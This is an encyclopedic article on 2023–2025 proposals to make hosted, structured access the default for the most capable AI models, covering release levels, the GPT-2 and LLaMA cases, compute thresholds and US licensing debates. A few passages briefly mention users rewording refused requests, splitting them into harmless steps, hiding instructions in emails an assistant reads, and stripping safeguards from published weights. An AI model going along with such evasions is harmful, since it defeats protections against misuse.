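# Policy proposals to make structured access the default for the most capable AI models, 2023–2025

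## How AI models are released and what structured access means

Structured access lets people use an AI model without giving them the model itself. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, decides who may use it and for what, and can change those terms later. The main alternative is to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, think tanks and some legislators proposed making structured access the normal or only lawful way to offer the most capable models. Under these proposals, publishing the weights of such models would require permission or be banned. Almost none of the proposals became binding, though by December 2026 bills on release approval were again before the US Congress.

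### Weights and fine-tuning

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model gets good at predicting its training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power has the whole model and can run it without Meta's knowledge.

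*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the two stages in which models are usually trained. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, and Meta also built in safety measures at this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. It takes far less data and computing than pre-training, so a university or small firm can adapt a model it could never have built. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without anyone else's agreement. Some providers also offer fine-tuning of hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and which customers reach through an app or a programming interface (API). The customer sends examples, and the provider does the training and can refuse.

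*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open source" for most downloadable models, because their developers withhold the training data and training pipeline. People often call any downloadable model "open source". The framework is a joint work of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

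### The range of release options

Release methods for AI models range from fully closed to fully open. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) sorted the release methods of systems announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
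| Gradual or staged | More access step by step, with time between steps to look for harm | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through an app or web page | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

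The provider keeps the weights at both the hosted and API levels, and "hosted access" in the broader sense covers both. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a movement along the scale over time. At several levels, a developer can also choose whether to open access to everyone or gate it, admitting only people it has approved. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reworked the scale into seven levels, with separate levels for gated and ungated downloads.

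Solaiman did not name a best level. Releases towards the open end let outsiders audit and study a model, but the developer loses the means to control misuse. Those towards the closed end make control easier but concentrate power in a few rich companies. She found that after GPT-2 the more powerful language models, especially those from large companies, tended to stay closed, while models under six billion parameters were generally more open. Developers made nearly all of these decisions themselves, and no standards body existed to define responsible release.

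A model's place on the scale does not determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, distinguishes release (which components a developer makes available, and to whom) from access, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. Someone with only a laptop can download the weights of a very large model for free but can do little with them. A hosted chatbot may reach far more people even though its developer releases no weights.

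### Shevlane's definition of structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the approach and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls must prevent the user from using the system harmfully, whether on purpose or by accident, and from escaping the limits by modifying or rebuilding the system.

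Shevlane calls the limits on harmful use "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as a filter on the model's output, and others are procedural, such as customer vetting, rate limits, monitoring and bans. A developer that does not want its model giving medical diagnoses could try to remove medicine from the training data or, more simply, vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. "Modification and reproduction controls" protect the use controls, which people could otherwise remove. The developer keeps the weights and training code private, secures its servers against theft, and caps the number of queries so that nobody can train a copy on the model's answers.

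Shevlane bases his main argument on the fact that a model is both information (a file that people can copy and inspect) and a tool (something that does work). Before 2022, people debating responsible publication mostly asked which information to share. Shevlane thought this question had no good answer for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information enables only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get no text at all or find substitute code online and use the model without restriction. Giving people access to the tool while keeping the information avoids this dilemma, because the developer can allow some uses and not others.

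In principle, a developer could build such controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights. Shevlane thought this would be difficult and treated hosting as the standard case. But a hosted model with no rules, vetting or monitoring would hardly count as structured access. The depth of access can also differ between users. Shevlane suggested that approved researchers could see deeper into a model, or could send the developer an analysis tool to run on the weights and get back only the results. Later writers call such arrangements tiered access.

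Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access puts a great deal of power in the hands of AI companies. He replies that publishing weights spreads less power than people suppose, because each user gains the freedom to do as they like with the model but no say over what other users do. He also doubts that weak actors benefit most from free availability, since an employee cannot turn a worker-surveillance system on the boss. This is a decent reply to the claim that openness equals democracy, but it does not show that companies will decide well, and Shevlane does not claim that it does. He wanted structured access to be part of a wider framework, with standards from governments or civil society bodies, and he mentioned legal backing as one possibility, which the proposals of the following years took up.

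### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot recall published weights, because copies sit on machines that it does not control and often does not know about. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that there is no "undo" function if serious harm appears. Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are published. A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, but with published weights it can only offer a new version, which users may never install and which anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to avoid. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, and developers still have only limited means of preventing this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science.

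Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users get around them by rewording a request or by breaking it into harmless-looking steps. But with a hosted model, a provider that notices can block the account and tighten the filter.

A developer that waits too long to publish a model does some damage to research and competition but can still publish it, while one that publishes too early can no longer do anything about the model, only about its effects. How much this difference should matter depends on how likely serious harm is, since publishing a harmless model is just as irreversible.

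The benefit of keeping a model's weights private also depends on what other developers release. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2026 that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. It estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported in August 2026. If that gap holds, keeping one model's weights private delays open access to similar capabilities by only months. AISI thinks the delay is still worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare.

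### Practice up to spring 2023

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a model cautiously with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the others for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, four universities and institutes studied the model's possible misuse and biases under special agreements.

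OpenAI's team watched public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse, though it admitted that it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. The lack of observed misuse over nine months is consistent with the delay having worked and with it having been unnecessary. Meanwhile, students at two universities replicated the model, and one group published its version, so OpenAI could not have withheld the capability for long. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI had no control over any version after releasing it, and restricting model size was a crude way to limit misuse because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at dangerous tasks.

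OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, offering the model only through an API (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons for not publishing the model: selling access would pay for research, few outsiders could have run such a large model anyway, and hosting made it easier to respond to misuse, which the company found hard to predict. Customers had to pass a review before an application went live, and OpenAI said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. Shevlane took this as an early example of structured access. It also illustrates what worries critics, since OpenAI both judged the applications and earned money from them.

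Meta tried something in between with LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and the company granted access case by case to academics, government and civil society bodies, and industry laboratories. Approved applicants received the weights. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over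 open or closed A.I.*, reported that the leak had been described as the first of its kind from a major technology firm.

The leak was a failure of gated downloading, though it is sometimes taken as a failure of restricted access in general. Shevlane had warned that recipients of information pass it on, and Solaiman had written the month before that gating is unreliable once people can download the model. After the leak, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, observed that policy discussion was moving towards controlling both models and the computers that train them. Meta moved towards openness instead, publishing the weights of Llama 2 that July.

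### Company choices, recommended defaults and legal mandates

The companies themselves chose how to release all of these models. OpenAI's decision about GPT-3 bound only OpenAI, which could have reversed it at any time. The proposals that followed are easy to misread because they shift between voluntary choices like this one, recommended defaults and legal mandates.

A recommended default is advice to a whole field, which developers remain free to reject. In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with many AI companies among its members, issued guidelines that recommended against open release of the most capable models, as Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) notes. Under a legal mandate, the state forbids publication or requires a licence for it, and punishes developers who publish unlawfully. In a single paper, Seger and colleagues advise developers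 to consider alternatives to open release and separately tell governments that licensing, liability or fines may be necessary.

Company policies can also look like mandates. The version of Meta's safety framework listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" risk level. But Meta wrote this rule, decides whether a model has reached that level, and can change the rule.

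Requiring structured access by law needs a much stronger case than adopting it voluntarily. A company may withhold its own weights on a hunch, but a legislature that wants to stop everyone from publishing weights has to say which models it means, who tests them and why the restriction is worth the lost benefits. The Stanford brief, for example, argues that licensing and liability rules would fall hardest on open developers and that evidence of the extra risk from published weights was still limited, but it does not object to a firm keeping its own model closed.

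### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Any rule for "the most capable models" needs a way to identify which models it covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A capability threshold covers models that show specified abilities in tests, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

Training compute is easy to estimate. A standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies to a range of open models, is

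training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token, and in roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which agrees with the figure that Meta gives. The model is therefore above the line of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and below the line of 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US line.

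The formula also works for older models. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). For the largest LLaMA model, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.5 × 10^23. That model, whose leak caused alarm in March 2023, used about an eighteenth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part, so a model with a very large file size may have used relatively little training compute.

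A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure without running the model. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a poor one for some harms. The Stanford brief points out that people make sexual abuse imagery with image models that take far less compute to train than the models licensing proposals were meant to cover.

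A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and the result depends on how good the tests are. In 2025 several companies strengthened their safeguards because new models had triggered early warning tests, or because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds. Testing is harder when a model's weights are published, because others can then modify it. Seger and colleagues want assessors to consider what the model could become through fine-tuning, as well as what it does when tested. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for concern for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish than for a hosted one, where vetting and monitoring can reduce some of the risk.

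## Licensing proposals in the United States in 2023 and what they implied for model weights

Between May and September 2023, Microsoft, the head of OpenAI, a large group of researchers and two US senators all proposed requiring a government licence for developers of the most capable AI models. A licence permits something the law otherwise forbids. It is stricter than registration, under which a developer files information with the government and carries on, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). The 2023 proposals contained little about publishing weights, but some set conditions that a developer can meet only while it keeps the weights to itself. Under such a licence, hosted access is the only lawful way to offer a covered model.

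### Altman's testimony and Microsoft's blueprint

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to The Washington Times (2023). He also proposed a US or global agency that could take away a developer's licence, Cheddar reported. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who also testified, wanted a safety review before wide deployment and an agency with power to recall products. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

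Altman's word "release" could cover a hosted service as well as a download. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he explained that his company, OpenAI, shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft and gave everyone else access through its own services and an API. This let OpenAI monitor for misuse and respond to it, and also protected its intellectual property. A licence that required monitoring would therefore have obliged OpenAI to do something it already did and had commercial reasons to do.

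Nine days later, Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023). It called for a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Data centre operators would have duties too. AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, could run only in licensed data centres, which would provide a second way to stop them.

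Microsoft based part of its scheme on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The developer of a designated model would have to know the cloud on which the model was trained and now runs. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer would have to know the customer's identity. A developer that publishes weights cannot meet the first duty once strangers run copies on their own machines. The second duty is easier to reconcile with open weights because a cloud operator could check its customers, but no operator would check someone running the model at home. In a parallel paper for India, Microsoft tied the licence to security protections and compliance with export controls, according to The Northlines. Those conditions are also hard to reconcile with publishing weights that anyone abroad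 can download.

### The letter to Meta and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman. In a letter of 6 June 2023, they asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how his company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, whose weights had leaked in March. They conceded that full access to a model allows research that closed systems do not, and that centralisation could entrench the big technology firms. But they thought that, at least for the time being, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively. For example, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it.

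The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. They mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down after it gave wrong and troubling answers. Their worst examples of abuse involved Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and ChatGPT, which is closed. Their criticism of Meta's process was better supported, since they found no sign that the company had seriously considered what would happen if the weights spread beyond the approved researchers.

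Two of their questions came close to proposing structured access. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own computers, and whether it had a policy for withholding models from the public because of their capabilities or size. The letter had no legal force. VentureBeat reported that experts saw it as a threat to open-source AI and that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working to make LLaMA available for commercial use.

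In September the two senators published a five-part framework for an AI law. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes its proposal for an independent oversight body to license companies working on "sophisticated general purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, or on models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. According to Guha and colleagues, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, data governance, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants. People harmed by AI could have sued, and export controls would have limited transfers of the technology to adversary nations, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

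Guha and colleagues describe the framework's licence as a licence to deploy, while DailyAI took it to be a licence to develop. The licence conditions do not rule out publishing weights, since a developer can test a model before publishing it, document its data and report the incidents it hears about. The export controls would have been harder to satisfy, because published weights reach every country at once. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The framework did not become law, but the two senators took up the subject again in later bills.

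The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, proposed by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham in July 2023, would instead have licensed companies by size. Platforms classed as "dominant", based on user numbers and sales, would have needed a licence to operate. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test based on market size can miss the company with the most consequential model. For the same reason, the bill would not have covered a small laboratory that published the weights of a very capable model.

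### The three problems in *Frontier AI Regulation*

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They define "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They use "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any model of the time had abilities this dangerous.

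"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, bases its case for regulation on three problems. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that developers cannot reliably predict or detect everything a model can do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Capabilities also grow after release, as users fine-tune a model, connect it to a search engine or calculator, or discover that it solves harder problems when told to reason step by step. A developer may therefore learn only after publishing a model that it was worth withholding.

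The deployment safety problem is that safeguards fail once a model is in use. Attackers can reword refused requests or hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Models also often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, because a company and a propagandist may use the same advertising copy.

The proliferation problem concerns how quickly capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than could build it. Capabilities spread fastest when developers publish weights, but they also spread when thieves take the weights or competitors reproduce the results. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives an example of each. The spread was immediate for StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia open-sourced, and took about a week for LLaMA, whose weights leaked. It took about two years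 for OpenFold, an open reproduction of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. The paper calls open-sourcing potentially "an important public good" but considers it prudent to hold back dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe. It compares this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the maker has a fix. The comparison is imperfect because a software flaw usually has a fix, and nobody knew when, or whether, a dangerous model would have one.

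### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. First, experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Second, disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protections would let regulators see what developers were doing. Third, there would be a mechanism for ensuring that developers comply. The options range from voluntary certification, which the paper considers insufficient on its own, to a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine developers, to licensing.

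A supervisory authority punishes a developer after it breaks a rule, whereas a licensing body can stop the activity beforehand. The paper describes a licensing regime but would reserve it for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It does not recommend licensing for immediate use. People on both sides tend to forget its qualification that licensing could be an excessive burden if applied to the models of 2023.

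The proposed standards would require developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts test it, match its deployment to the assessed risk, and monitor it after release. The paper sketches four risk levels. The table's last column is an inference from the duties at each level and does not appear in the paper.

| Assessed risk | Example | Developer's duties | Could it publish the weights? |
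|---|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even after later enhancements | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | None beyond other AI laws | Yes |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person can | Keep weights from high-risk parties; monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months | Not during the monitoring period |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Check customers, restrict fine-tuning, ban some uses, monitor strictly | No |
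| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design new pandemic pathogens and order their manufacture | Do not deploy; protect from theft; consider deletion | No |

The third level matters most for structured access. A model at this level is too dangerous to publish but too useful to ban, so the paper proposes supervised use on the developer's terms.

### From a deployment licence to a limit on publishing

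A developer would need a deployment licence to publish a covered model's weights, even without a clause about open release, because Anderljung and colleagues count open-sourcing as a form of broad deployment, alongside chatbots and APIs. The regulator would grant and sustain the licence only if the developer complied with the safety standards, so the developer's duties would continue after release.

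One of these duties is to monitor the model. The paper suggests repeating a light risk assessment about every three months and following how people build on the model. A company that hosts its model can inspect its own usage records. A company that has published the weights can read papers and forums, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it cannot see private use. The developer must also strengthen the safeguards promptly if new information raises the model's risk level, and be able to withdraw the model at short notice, but it can do neither for copies on other people's computers.

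When a developer applied to publish a model's weights, a regulator could refuse, or it could waive the duties if the model was harmless enough not to need them. Before waiving them, it would have to assess what the model could do after strangers had removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it. In practice, developers could publish only models that were safe without safeguards, and would have to host the rest. Revoking a licence would also be a weaker threat against a developer that had published its model, because existing copies would keep working, whereas a hosted service would end.

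Anderljung and colleagues suggest "not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe", so that a model can still be withdrawn. In a footnote, they give the ability to change access after release as a key reason for staged release or structured access. They also quote a blunter statement from Jason Matheny, the RAND Corporation's chief executive, who wanted a licensing regime under which models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

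Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed licensing but reached the same conclusion. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which grew out of a review of the white paper, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. Insisting on a guarantee therefore means keeping the model from the public and offering a narrow service instead. An open model could never give the same assurance as an approved closed one, even if both were trained in exactly the same way, because users could retrain the open model.

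Howard's argument is correct about licences that require continuing control. It is less convincing about licensing in general, because regulators approve drugs and aircraft without a guarantee that nobody will misuse them. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if it added significantly to the risk people already posed without the model. A licence that required only tests and paperwork before release, roughly what Blumenthal and Hawley outlined, could still allow open release of models that passed.

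### Licences to train and licences to deploy

*Frontier AI Regulation* describes a licence that a developer would need before training a model. The developer would have to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run. The paper argues for starting this early because thieves can steal a model before its release, staff may use it internally for months, and a company might never deploy it widely but use it to produce inventions to sell. It also cites the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal registration of people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

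A training licence does not by itself forbid publishing model weights, since a regulator could approve the training run without setting terms for release. But requiring a developer to protect weights from theft achieves little if the developer may then publish them, so a security condition makes most sense alongside a later decision about release. A deployment licence without a training licence does not address theft or internal use.

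The paper suggests a possible compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a training licence, probably more than anyone had used for a single model by then. It also notes that published weights create a loophole, because a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and publish it, and someone else could then continue the training past the threshold. As a possible remedy, it suggests minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, that is, from 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below the licensing threshold but been subject to the publication requirements. The largest LLaMA model of 2023, at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been exempt from both.

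The paper contains no separate licence for publishing weights. With one, a regulator could have approved hosting quickly, since it could reverse a mistake, and taken longer over publication. But it would also have had to decide whether people who adapt published weights need their own licences. Guha and colleagues ask when an update to a model is large enough to require a new licence. That is hard to decide when one company makes all the updates, and harder when thousands of people may each produce a changed version of published weights.

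### Capture and concentration of power

Many critics noted that the AI industry itself was asking for licences. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, describe the lobbying as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A licence adds costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. The regulator also needs expertise that is mostly found in the companies it regulates. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so it gives little indication of what licensing alone would add.

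Anderljung and colleagues had themselves raised regulatory capture and centralisation as risks. They proposed subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and waiting periods before officials can work for companies they have regulated. They also proposed exempting models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. A start-up that builds an app on another company's licensed model would not need a training licence.

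These measures would help small companies that want to train large models. They would do much less for universities and small firms that depend on weights from a larger developer, because exempting a laboratory from licensing does not help if Meta cannot publish the model the laboratory wants to study. This seems to be the more serious objection for model weights, and subsidies for compliance do not address it.

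The companies' argument for licensing could still be right even though they had an interest in it, and that interest later changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

Howard also worries that people with the full model can study its weights, retrain it and use it to build better models, while everyone else can do only what the service permits. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he expects companies, criminals and governments to do almost anything to get full access, including bribery and theft. He thinks a licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor describe more ordinary dangers of relying on a few models. A single security flaw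 could affect thousands of apps, and a job applicant could be rejected everywhere because all the employers use the same screening model. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and so influence their users' opinions.

Much of this concentration would exist without a licence, since OpenAI and others already kept their best weights private. A licence adds a legal barrier for a company that would prefer to publish its weights. Anderljung and colleagues see regulation as a way of moving power from companies to accountable governments, though they concede that a government could abuse it.

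The underlying disagreement is about what happens when everyone has a dangerous capability. Howard thinks most people will use powerful models to create and protect, and that many defenders with full access will find threats sooner than a few companies could. This has often been true of software, but it is less clear for biological weapons, where one attacker may do great harm before defenders can respond. Anderljung and colleagues leave the balance between attack and defence open. Howard would regulate harmful uses and secure sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories. The white paper also calls for DNA suppliers to screen orders, but expresses doubt that rules on use will restrain terrorists or hostile states.

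Howard also argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Given the progress of the following three years, that estimate looks far too low, and his case is stronger without it.

### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a malicious developer could simply train a model without a licence, so the government would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. Their evidence is that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate the cost halves about every 15 months, and a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, could be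 trained for less than $1 million. Training it took 384 graphics processors 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they give. Their estimate therefore requires a price near the bottom of that range, though they note that bulk buyers usually pay less.

From this they conclude that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most. But a few years may be worth having if defenders use them to prepare, and the most capable models can remain expensive even as last year's become cheap. Anderljung and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on frontier models staying expensive to build. If millions of people could build them, they write, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against harm. They also suggest lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. That would keep the rule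 covering the same capabilities, but it would bring in more developers each year and so make the surveillance problem worse.

Howard goes further and calls control of computing power impossible, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet to train large models. He cites Folding@home and SETI@home, which show that such volunteers exist, though neither project trained a frontier model. He also claims that only surveillance of all computers and the bombing of data centres could secure the compliance the white paper calls for. That would be true of a rule that had to stop every unlicensed model, but a weaker rule could still restrain companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which have offices, assets and staff in the United States. The weights that mattered most in 2023 came from companies like these.

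Guha and colleagues are more concerned with the regulator's daily work. A crash test imitates the accidents that cars have, but a foundation model has no single purpose, so it is hard to say what a test should imitate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that a government can license some AI products, at least those with narrow uses. It had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and was trying out plans that let makers agree certain updates with it in advance. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, longer than the roughly six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. Guha and colleagues suggest trying out the tests in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies test products under supervision, before licensing starts. This would give a regulator experience, but someone would still have to decide which results should block a release.

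A US licensing requirement would also have to withstand challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give model algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out licensing. It adds that the licensing agency would need clear legal authority and would have to follow administrative law procedures.

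Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based, because companies rarely want to give up a large market. This could work for a hosted service, which deals directly with its customers and usually wants revenue from them. But a foreign group that posts weights online for free has no sales to lose, and a US regulator could do little except pursue the websites that host the weights and the American companies that use them.

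## The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper on open-sourcing highly capable models, September 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* had treated publishing weights as one of several kinds of deployment. Two months later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, released *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which deals only with publication. In it, Seger and colleagues argue that some upcoming models should not be published, at least not initially. Its 22 authors include Markus Anderljung, who had led the licensing white paper. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or commit any author's employer to anything.

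### "Highly capable" models and "extreme" risks

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* defines open-sourcing as making at least a model's architecture and trained weights freely available to the public. The definition applies whatever the licence terms, because people who intend serious harm will ignore them.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" defines a "highly capable" model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. It avoids the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still be dangerous. It defines extreme risks as those of "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". A footnote illustrates the scale with another paper's examples of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

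A developer cannot tell from these definitions whether a particular model is covered. The definitions also measure different things, since a model could outperform people at most office work without helping anyone build a weapon. But researchers have shown that narrow tools for drug discovery can help design chemical weapons. The authors urge care with such tools but leave them outside the paper's scope. That boundary has since become harder to draw. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange, one of the paper's 22 authors, expects people to put biological questions to AI agents, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results.

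The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some highly capable models of the near future may make extreme harm possible.
2. Publishing such models would help attackers more than defenders.
3. Developers can get much of the value of openness in other ways, at less risk.
4. So some of these models should not be published, at least not initially.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, but its argument depends on future models being different.

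### The evidence for extreme harm

The authors thought that models in 2023 were arguably still below the critical level for the most extreme risks. Most of their evidence that later models might cross it comes from biology. Anthropic had reported, after tests by biosecurity experts, that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone. The company thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become serious in two or three years.

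The paper is unclear about how soon to expect the danger. The main text says it is prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough for specific extreme risks, but a later footnote says the paper makes no prediction about how risky that generation will be. The two statements are compatible, since a precaution doesn't require a forecast, but they give a government little help in deciding when to act.

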